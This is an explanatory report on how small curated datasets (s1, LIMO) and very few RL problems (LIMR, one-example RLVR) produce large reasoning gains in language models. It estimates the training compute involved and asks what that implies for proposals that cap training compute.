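# Small curated datasets that produce large reasoning gains in language models, and what they imply for limits on training compute

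## Base models, further training and how compute is counted

Developers build a large language model in two stages. Pretraining, which has usually taken nearly all of the computation, produces a model that predicts text. Post-training then turns it into a model that answers questions, follows instructions or works through hard problems step by step. In 2025, several research groups reported that post-training on about a thousand worked solutions, or in one case on a single mathematics problem, raised a model's scores on reasoning tests almost as much as post-training on datasets many times larger.

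The result matters for some AI policy proposals that would let companies build powerful AI only as a tool that responds when asked. They would forbid or restrict agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, using software tools and reacting to the results. To enforce this distinction, the proposals would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model. The cap can prevent a permitted model from being turned into an agent only if that step takes a great deal of computation. If a thousand examples and an afternoon on rented hardware are enough, the restriction would have to be enforced some other way. Results about reasoning may not carry over to agents, however, since solving a competition problem is quite different from running a long project.

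### Pretraining and post-training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. Its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token given the preceding text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. It will continue a proof from its opening, but it may either answer a question or follow it with more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

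All training after that point is post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives one complete recipe, which follows the usual order. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, trained them on example answers, then trained them to favour better answers over worse ones, and finished with reinforcement learning. Many of the small-data experiments use Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba releases both as base models and as instruction-tuned versions that have already been through post-training of this sort. It matters which version an experiment starts from, because a thousand examples added to an instruction-tuned model come on top of a great many earlier ones.

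### Imitation and reward

Two methods of post-training lie behind the 2025 results. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researcher collects questions with good answers attached, and training moves the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write exactly those answers. Formally, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

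Here x is the question, y is the example answer, y_t is its t-th token, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives that token after the question and the answer so far. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore acts mostly on the places where the example differs from what the model would have written. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, so SFT differs from it mainly in the choice of text.

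Another model usually writes the long solutions in these datasets. Researchers call this stronger model the teacher, and they call training a weaker student model on its outputs distillation. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of distillation as transferring the stronger model's capabilities to the weaker one. A count of the student's training compute does not include the compute used to train the teacher.

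Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced, needs no worked answers. The model receives a question and writes its own attempt, called a rollout, and a program then checks the result by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code against tests. In the *Tülu 3* version the check v(x, y) returns 10 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other, and training maximises

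$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,v(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]$$

The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of the starting model. Lambert and colleagues found that more drift typically meant lower average scores across all their tests, even when the skill being trained improved.

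GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an algorithm that turns right-or-wrong marks into updates to a model. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, reports that most current RLVR systems use it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During that training, the model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four attempts are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the correctness check.

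The main difference between the two methods is that RLVR can only strengthen what the model already manages at least occasionally, while SFT can also push it towards text that it would almost never have produced by itself.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In SFT for reasoning, each example consists of a trace followed by the answer, and the model learns to reproduce both. RLVR usually checks only the answer and places no constraint on what the model writes in the trace.

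Longer traces help on hard problems because they let a model do more computation before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do very little if it has to answer immediately, however hard the problem. Writing out steps also lets the model use earlier results in later tokens, which breaks a long calculation into a series of short ones, and gives it room to check a result and try another approach if it fails.

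The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a set format. Over the run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its responses grew steadily longer. This correlation does not prove that longer responses caused the improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that both length and accuracy jumped when the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. That is stronger evidence, but it still comes from one run without a control.

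*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites work in which accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning traces get longer. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

### Counting compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on real numbers. For a language model there is a simple estimate of the total. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Hence

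training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared this rule with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The rule also underestimates compute when most of the training text comes in very long sequences.

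Qwen2.5-32B makes a useful worked example, since several of the small-data experiments build on it. Qwen's model card lists 32.5 billion parameters, or 31.0 billion without the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Alibaba puts the pretraining data for the series at up to 18 trillion tokens. With 32 billion parameters the estimate is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two exact parameter counts give 3.5 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the choice between them makes little difference. Either total is about a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities.

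The same rule applies to SFT. For example, a thousand solutions of 10,000 tokens each contain ten million tokens, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one part in 1.8 million of its pretraining compute. RLVR takes more compute per question because the model must generate its attempts, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, before it can learn from them.

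Papers on post-training more often report GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of running time on one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI training. To convert, one multiplies:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × the chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language model training. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Nvidia's H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, so an H100-hour at 40% utilisation provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

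By that measure, pretraining Qwen2.5-32B would take about 2.4 million H100-hours, or a thousand chips running for a little over three months. The pass over a thousand solutions would take about 80 minutes on one chip, although in practice a model of this size needs several chips just to fit in memory during ordinary training. GPU-hours are hard to interpret without knowing the type of chip. Epoch AI's worked example, for instance, uses Nvidia's older V100, whose peak performance is an eighth of the H100's.

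For reinforcement learning, the hardware method is often easier because it covers both generating text and learning from it. Lambert and colleagues ran the last stage of training for their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, for 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or 11,776 GPU-hours. That is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP if the chips were H100s at 40% utilisation. The true figure is probably lower, since chips that generate text tend to run well below their peak. Even the higher estimate is less than 0.05% of the compute Meta used to pretrain the base model.

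### What researchers expected before the small-data results

Post-training thus already took little compute compared with pretraining, but strong reasoning looked like an exception. At the end of 2024, the common expectation was that it required large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had said it used to train o1. DeepSeek-R1 strengthened that view soon afterwards. Its developers also used hundreds of thousands of worked examples to train smaller models, which made distillation look like a large undertaking too.

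OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, credited "large-scale reinforcement learning" for the model, which ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. DeepSeek published far more detail when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples to distill the reasoning ability into smaller models.

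Lambert and colleagues had achieved much less with a smaller effort. They applied RLVR with roughly 30,000 prompts, and their 8-billion-parameter Tülu model went from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The comparison with DeepSeek's result is a poor test of the effect of scale. DeepSeek started from a far larger base model, whereas the Tülu model had already been through two rounds of post-training. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu run also cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, a sixteenth of R1-Zero's initial limit.

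o1 and R1 showed that a large training effort was enough to improve reasoning, but they didn't test whether a smaller one would also work. OpenAI called its training process "highly data-efficient" but gave no number. Early in 2025, two projects, s1 and LIMO, tested a smaller effort directly by training on about a thousand worked solutions or fewer.

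## Fine-tuning on about a thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, released in January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues looked for the simplest way to make an ordinary model reason well and do better when it wrote for longer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked solutions and reported that the result beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics. LIMO followed in February, using 817 examples and the same starting model. Neither team ran any reinforcement learning of its own.

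### How the s1 team chose its questions

The team began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Slightly more than half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems taken from websites. The rest included 11,999 problems from the MATH set, science olympiad questions, AIME papers from 1983 to 2021, law and logic questions from American admissions tests, and 999 crossword puzzles. Two small sets were new, one of 182 questions from Stanford's qualifying exams for doctoral students in statistics and one of 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in job interviews. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated a reasoning trace and a solution for every question. To keep test questions out of the training data, the team removed any question that shared a long enough run of words with one of its three tests.

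It then reduced the pool in three stages, which it called quality, difficulty and diversity.

The quality stage first dropped the questions on which the call to Gemini had failed, leaving 54,116. It then dropped those with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581. It did not check whether Gemini's solutions were right.

To filter for difficulty, the team gave each question to two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark their answers. The team discarded any question that either model got right, which left 24,496. Because the team planned to fine-tune the 32B model, this step selected questions which that model could not yet answer correctly.

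For diversity, Claude sorted the remaining questions by subject, using the American Mathematical Society's classification. A program then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, until it had 1,000 questions in 50 subjects. Within each subject, it ranked questions from longest to shortest trace, and the odds of being drawn halved at each step down the ranking. Geometry, number theory and combinatorics are the largest subjects, but the set also covers quantum theory, biology and astronomy. The finished dataset, s1K, holds about 4.7 million tokens, or 4,700 per example.

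The team chose 384 of the thousand examples directly, outside the random draw, from sources it already trusted. These were correct solutions to AIME questions, to questions from GPQA (a set of graduate-level science problems), and to MATH problems with traces longer than 5,600 tokens.

When the team had Claude 3.7 mark the final s1K dataset, it judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted this because they cared more about capturing the process of reasoning than the right answers. The errors are probably concentrated in the 616 solutions that were not placed by hand. The 384 hand-placed solutions had already passed a check for correctness, so if the two rounds of marking agreed, only about 150 of the other 616 were right, or one in four. The training still worked, which suggests that the model learned how to work through problems from these examples and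 picked up few new facts. But a solution can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer, and the team did not train a comparison model on correct solutions alone, so it is unknown how much the errors hurt the model's performance.

### Training and scores

Training consisted of five passes over the thousand examples and took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. In a trial run, the team limited examples to 4,096 tokens, which cut off the end of 74% of them. The resulting model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and wrote an average of 20,721 tokens of reasoning per problem. With the examples left whole, the model scored 50.0% and averaged 6,984 tokens. The team's explanation is that a truncated example usually has no final answer, so the model gets little practice at finishing a trace and answering. On the other two tests, truncating the examples made the traces about 60% and 90% longer but lowered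 accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

Those tests were MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest-to-guess science questions in GPQA. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The scores below are percentages. "Wait" refers to budget forcing, a way of making the model continue its reasoning.

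| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with "Wait" twice | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1 with "Wait" four times | 56.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
| s1.1 (same questions, new traces) | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| s1.1 with "Wait" twice | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

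Fine-tuning raised the model's AIME score from 8 of 30 problems to 15, and budget forcing added two more. The paper's headline scores for s1 are 56.7% on AIME, 93.0% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA, but no single setting produced all three. The AIME score comes from four uses of "Wait" and the other two from two uses, so the paper reports the best setting for each test, chosen using the test results. This selection has a small effect, about a point on the larger tests.

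The abstract's claim that s1 beat o1-preview "by up to 27%" refers to the relative difference between their AIME scores, 56.7% and 44.6%. In percentage points, s1 led by 12.1 on AIME and 7.5 on MATH500, while o1-preview stayed 13.7 ahead on GPQA. Training on a thousand examples, most of them mathematical, brought the model past o1-preview in mathematics but closed less than half the gap between them on GPQA's science questions.

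The comparison with the teacher model is more informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 60.0% on AIME 2024 when Muennighoff and colleagues entered the problems by hand, and the student solved one fewer problem. They could not obtain the teacher's scores on the other two tests.

These numbers are all from early 2025. By March of that year, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting had scored 83.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.9% on MATH500, and neither test now separates the strongest models.

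### Budget forcing

The s1 model writes its reasoning trace, then a marker that ends it, and then its answer. Budget forcing is a small change to the software that runs the model. It can shorten or lengthen the reasoning without further training.

To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the end marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", when the trace reaches a token limit. The model then has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

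To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks the end marker when the model is about to produce it and adds the word "Wait" to the trace. The model then continues from there, and in worked solutions the text after "Wait" is usually a second look at something. In the team's example, the model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It spells out the word, counts 2 and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, lists the letters again and arrives at 3.

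The choice of word made some difference. With two extensions, "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and a plain continuation with no added word each gave 50.0%. That one-problem gap is too small to say much about "Wait" in particular. On GPQA, all three words gave 59.6%. The plain continuation gave 55.1%, lower than the score with no extension. Prompting the model to reconsider seems to help more than just making it continue.

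The team also tried other ways of controlling length. Stating a token limit in the question failed because the model could not count its own tokens. Stating a limit on the number of steps failed because the model wrote longer steps when the limit was low. A third method sampled whole attempts until one fit within a given length, but accuracy fell as the permitted length rose. The team suspects that short traces tend to come from attempts that found the right approach at once, while long ones often contain a mistake and the backtracking that followed it. A long trace can therefore be a sign that the model made a mistake, and making a trace longer helps only if the extra text contains something useful.

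To compare the methods, Muennighoff and colleagues ran each one at several lengths and took the average slope between pairs of runs:

$$\text{average slope} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{p_j - p_i}{t_j - t_i}$$

Here n is the number of runs, ordered from the shortest reasoning to the longest, t_i is the number of reasoning tokens in the i-th run, and p_i is its accuracy. Budget forcing had a positive slope and reached 56.7% accuracy, while no other method exceeded 40.0%. But the slope combines the effect of cutting traces short with the effect of extending them. Cutting a trace off in the middle of a calculation lowers accuracy, so a curve that includes such runs will rise steeply even if extending a finished trace does nothing. According to the paper, the wide range of accuracies in its results comes partly from shortening, which behaves predictably. Extension alone accounts for the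 rise from 50.0% to 56.7%.

The AIME score had flattened by six uses of "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, also limits how long the model can reason. In a related experiment that asked the model for up to 512 steps, its output exceeded the window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems and the score dropped sharply.

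The clearest later evidence comes from s1.1, which the same team released a week after s1, using the same thousand questions with new traces from DeepSeek-R1. Adding "Wait" once or twice left s1.1's scores unchanged at 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, though it added one point on MATH500 and three on GPQA. One plausible reason is that R1's traces already contain a lot of checking and second attempts, so a model trained on them does both unprompted, leaving fewer errors to fix by adding "Wait". On this evidence, budget forcing looks more like a fix for a model that stops too early than a general way to turn more computation into better answers.

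Budget forcing also contributed less to the overall result than the attention it received suggests. Of the 30 points s1 gained on AIME, 23.3 came from fine-tuning and 6.7 from budget forcing.

### How much the selection contributed

The team argued that its three criteria were essential and tested this by training on other sets from the same pool. A thousand questions picked at random from those that had passed the quality stage gave 36.7% on AIME. A thousand spread evenly over the subjects, regardless of difficulty, gave 26.7%, the same as the model before fine-tuning. The team's chosen thousand gave 50.0%, and all 59,000 questions in the pool gave 53.3%.

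On AIME, selection seems to matter more than the mere presence of reasoning traces. A random thousand added 10 points and the selected thousand added 23. On MATH500, however, nearly any thousand of Gemini's traces would have delivered most of the gain. The model started at 84.0% and reached 90.6% with the random set, 91.2% with the diverse set and 93.0% with s1K. On GPQA, the thousand longest traces beat s1K by 59.6% to 57.6%. The evidence for careful selection therefore comes largely from 30 AIME problems. Even there, the team's 95% interval runs from the longest-trace set being 36.7 points worse than s1K to no difference.

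The comparison with the full pool has a similar weakness. Its interval runs from 13.3 points below s1K to 20 points above, which is compatible with a large advantage for more data. The pool also contains much easier questions. More than half of its questions had failed the team's own filters, most of them because a Qwen model could already solve them. The experiment therefore compares a thousand hard questions with the same thousand plus many easier ones. A run on all 24,496 questions that survived the difficulty filter would have been a better test of whether quantity helps, but the paper does not include one. The experiment does show that s1K gave this model most of the benefit of the larger pool in a small fraction of the training time.

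The teacher made at least as much difference as some of the filters. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's, and changing nothing else, raised the score without budget forcing from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2025, an exam held after the first version of s1 came out. The share of correct solutions also rose, from 53.6% to 63.0%, so it is hard to tell whether the better reasoning style or the better answers caused the gains. Traces from Claude 3.7 gave worse results than R1's, but the team did not publish those scores.

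### LIMO's examples

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by a group mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made a stronger claim from a similar experiment. The name stands for "less is more", after LIMA, a 2023 project that taught a model to follow instructions with 1,000 examples. The first version, from February 2025, used 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500.

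The project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), records the release of a second version of the paper on 30 July 2025, with a new dataset of 800 examples and a new model. The revised paper reports that this model scores 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH500. The earlier, lower scores are for the model trained on 817 examples. The rest of this report cites the July version.

Ye and colleagues started from a larger pool than the s1 team, tens of millions of mathematics problems, and filtered more strictly for difficulty. They first gave each problem to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, and dropped it if the model succeeded within four attempts. Then they had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained on its 800,000 examples, try each remaining problem 32 times, and kept only those it solved one to three times. This removed problems that were too easy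 and those the model never solved, some of which would be impossible or have a wrong answer on file. The filtering left 2,125 problems, perhaps one in ten thousand of the original pool.

Three reasoning models then wrote several solutions to each problem: DeepSeek-R1, the distilled model from the previous step, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The authors read through a number of these and agreed on what the good ones had in common, such as thorough working, checks along the way and a willingness to consider alternatives. To score thousands of solutions by these standards, they used a simple formula:

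- 30% for the length of the solution
- 20% for words that signal checking, such as "check" and "verify"
- 25% for tentative words, such as "perhaps" and "might"
- 25% for connecting words, such as "therefore" and "since"

The word counts are relative to length, so a long solution doesn't score higher just for containing more words. The team took the best-scoring solution to each problem, ranked the problems by that score and kept the top 800.

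The formula is a crude measure of quality, because a long trace full of "perhaps" and "check" would score well even if its checks were poor. It measures how closely a trace resembles the exploratory, self-correcting style of the new reasoning models.

### Testing trace quality and difficulty

The style of the solutions affected performance. For 500 of the questions, Ye and colleagues collected several correct solutions each and sorted them by score into five levels, from L1 (lowest) to L5. They fine-tuned a separate model on each level, so all five trained on the same questions and only on correct answers. The model trained on L5 did best on both AIME and MATH500, and performance fell with each lower level.

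This is better evidence than the s1 comparisons because it holds the questions and the correctness of the answers fixed. It also fits the finding that s1 could learn from wrong solutions. It does not show which feature of the traces was responsible. Length makes up almost a third of the score, so the L5 traces were probably longer. The five levels may also contain different proportions of traces from the three teachers. If most of the L5 traces came from the strongest teacher, the experiment would partly show again that a better teacher produces a better student.

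*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compares fine-tuning on LIMO's selected data with fine-tuning on examples from OpenThoughts, a larger collection that the paper labels low-quality. It reports that LIMO's advantage shrinks as the student model becomes more capable. The models compared have about 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold at the size that s1 and LIMO used.

To test the effect of difficulty, Ye and colleagues built three sets of 500 problems: easy ones from MATH (levels 1 and 2), harder ones from MATH (levels 3 to 5), and past AIME problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. Changing only the problems raised the score on AIME 2024 by 16 points, to 51.5% for the model trained on past AIME problems. That model also scored 91.2% on MATH500 without having seen a MATH problem during fine-tuning, which suggests that at least some of the benefit comes from difficulty itself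 rather than from practice on the same competition. Harder problems also lead to longer solutions, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of trace length either.

### What LIMO's scores compare

On the team's own measurements, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 16.5% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 95.6% on MATH500. The s1 paper reports higher starting scores for the same model, so part of the apparent gain depends on how each team ran its tests.

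Scores also rose on material unlike the training data. On Chinese-language problems from the 2024 Chinese high school mathematics league, the model went from 27.3% to 84.2%. On GPQA, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, it went from 48.0% to 70.7%, far above s1. LIMO's 800 examples are all mathematics, so they can hardly have produced this gain by supplying knowledge of those subjects. A better explanation is that the model learned to work at length and check its results.

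The abstract reports a "45.8% absolute improvement across diverse benchmarks", which is LIMO's lead over another fine-tuned model, not its gain over the starting model. The team made that other model by fine-tuning the same starting model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath. Averaged over all ten tests, the starting model scored 49.9%, the NuminaMath model 32.3% and LIMO 78.1%. LIMO therefore gained 28.2 points over the starting model, while fine-tuning on the NuminaMath examples made the model much worse. The abstract's "previous fine-tuned models", with 6.5% on AIME 2024, are also this one NuminaMath model.

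LIMO's higher scores than the model trained on NuminaMath show that a lot of poorly suited data can do harm. They are weak evidence that a small dataset is better than a large one, since the NuminaMath solutions are ordinary step-by-step answers and the model was learning to write those instead of long traces. The comparison with OpenThoughts is fairer, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 114,000 solutions in that dataset. The model trained on them reached 50.2% on AIME 2024 and averaged 58.3%, still about 20 points behind LIMO. However, its score on a set of elementary school problems fell from 56.7% to 39.0%, and it is hard to see why training on a strong teacher's solutions would cause that. Unfinished or badly formatted answers might explain the drop, but the paper does not investigate it.

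LIMO's own experiment with dataset size avoids these problems, because every set comes from the same ranked list of 2,125 problems:

| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

The first 400 examples raised the AIME score by 41 points, and the next 1,600 raised it by another 12. Ye and colleagues read this as an early plateau, which is fair for MATH500, where there was little room left to improve. On AIME, the harder test, the score was still rising at 2,000 examples, even though the later examples ranked lower on the team's own measure of quality. The result supports the claim that a few hundred examples can produce large gains, but not the slogan that less is more.

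The size of the student model mattered much more than any of this. After the same fine-tuning on 800 examples, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, and one with 72 billion scored 68.3%.

### The starting point was not a base model

Both papers call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their "base model", meaning the model they started from, but it had already been instruction-tuned. Before either team fine-tuned it, it could write step-by-step solutions and scored around 80% on MATH500.

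s1 and LIMO both suggest that pretraining had already given the model the ability to reason and that their examples merely activated it. Ye and colleagues made this their central hypothesis and compared two generations of Qwen to support it, but both of those models were instruction-tuned. Some of the groundwork may therefore have come from Alibaba's post-training, and neither experiment can separate its contribution from that of pretraining. Separating them would require fine-tuning the Qwen2.5-32B base model on the same examples and comparing the results. Without that comparison, s1 and LIMO show that about a thousand examples can turn a finished assistant into a reasoning model, which is a smaller step than starting from a model that only predicts text.

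## Reinforcement learning on a single problem

s1 and LIMO both taught by imitation, using solutions that stronger models had written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems with known answers, and in 2025 researchers found that it could also work with very few of them. In February, the group behind LIMO cut a training set from 8,523 problems to 1,389 without losing accuracy. In April, another group cut one to a single problem.

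### Choosing problems by their learning curves

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. They trained it on 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH and recorded how much reward each problem earned in each pass over the data. Some problems earned almost nothing throughout and others earned full marks almost at once. The team looked for problems between these extremes by comparing each problem's curve with the average curve:

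$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2}$$

Here r_i^k is the reward on problem i in pass k, and r̄^k is the average reward over all problems in that pass. A problem whose reward matches the average in every pass scores 1, and a problem that the model always solves scores 0, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then equal. The team kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6.

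A fresh model trained on those 1,389 problems averaged 58.1% over AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, an easier American competition. Training on all 8,523 gave 57.0%, a random 1,389 gave 49.4%, and the untrained model scored 40.5%. The selected set's lead over the full set is seven problems on MATH500 and less than one on AMC, so the two are best treated as equal. Its lead over the random set is much larger, about 60 problems on MATH500 alone. But the team had to train on all the problems before it could pick the useful ones, so the method saves no compute the first time.

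Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7B model on the s1 and LIMO examples. It averaged 38.0% after training on s1, slightly worse than without fine-tuning, and 45.7% after training on LIMO. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes better use of scarce data in small models. Example length may explain part of the difference, because the average s1 example is about 4,700 tokens long and Qwen2.5-Math models have a context window of 4,096 tokens.

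### How GRPO works

LIMR used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network, called the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO needs no critic, because it judges each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. For G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

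If three of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.29, and each incorrect attempt has an advantage of about −0.77.

More generally, if a share p of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer outcome therefore gets more weight per attempt. Among eight attempts, a single success gets +2.65 and a single failure gets −2.65.

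The advantages enter the policy-gradient loss, which training minimises:

$$L_{PG} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

In this formula q is the problem, o_i is the i-th attempt, and π_old is the model as it was when it wrote the attempt. The ratio ρ_i starts at 1 and rises as the attempt becomes more probable. Once a good attempt is more than 1 + ε times as probable as before, making it more probable no longer lowers the loss. The limit matters because the software makes several updates from each batch of attempts, so by the later updates the model differs from the one that wrote them.

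### One problem in every batch

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, asked how far they could shrink the training set before performance fell. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the model used in LIMR. They drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, many from competitions.

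To rank the problems, they first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps. They recorded its accuracy on each problem in each pass and calculated the variance:

$$v_i = \mathrm{var}(s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,E})$$

Here s_{i,e} is the accuracy on problem i in pass e, and E is the number of passes. A high variance means the model's success rate on the problem changed a lot during training. As with LIMR, this ranking required a training run on the whole pool.

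The top-ranked problem is about the wind pressure on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. The model has to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

The pressure is P = kAV³, so the first set of figures gives k = 4 / (2 × 512) = 1/256. The second set gives V³ = 32 × 256 / 4 = 2,048, so V is about 12.70. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, which is slightly too high.

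The base model could already nearly solve this problem. In 128 attempts, it usually completed every step up to the cube root, and 57.8% of its final answers were 12.7 or 12.70. Only 6.3% were 12.8, the answer that earned the reward. Training with the answer corrected to 12.7 gave similar test scores.

For the one-problem runs, the team filled each batch with 128 copies of the chosen problem. In slides about the work, Wang explains that the training software required at least one example for every GPU. The model attempted each copy eight times, for a total of 1,024 attempts per step. A full run of 2,000 steps therefore used a single problem but included about two million attempts at it, each of which takes computation.

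At a success rate of 6.3%, about 40% of the groups of eight would contain at least one rewarded attempt. The model could therefore start learning in the first step, which it could not have done with a problem it never solved.

The full loss combined the policy-gradient term with two others:

$$L = L_{PG} + \beta L_{KL} + \alpha L_{entropy}, \qquad \beta = 0.001,\ \alpha = -0.001$$

The KL term penalises drift from the starting model. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Because α is negative, the last term rewards higher entropy, which keeps the model generating different ways of writing its answer.

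### Test results

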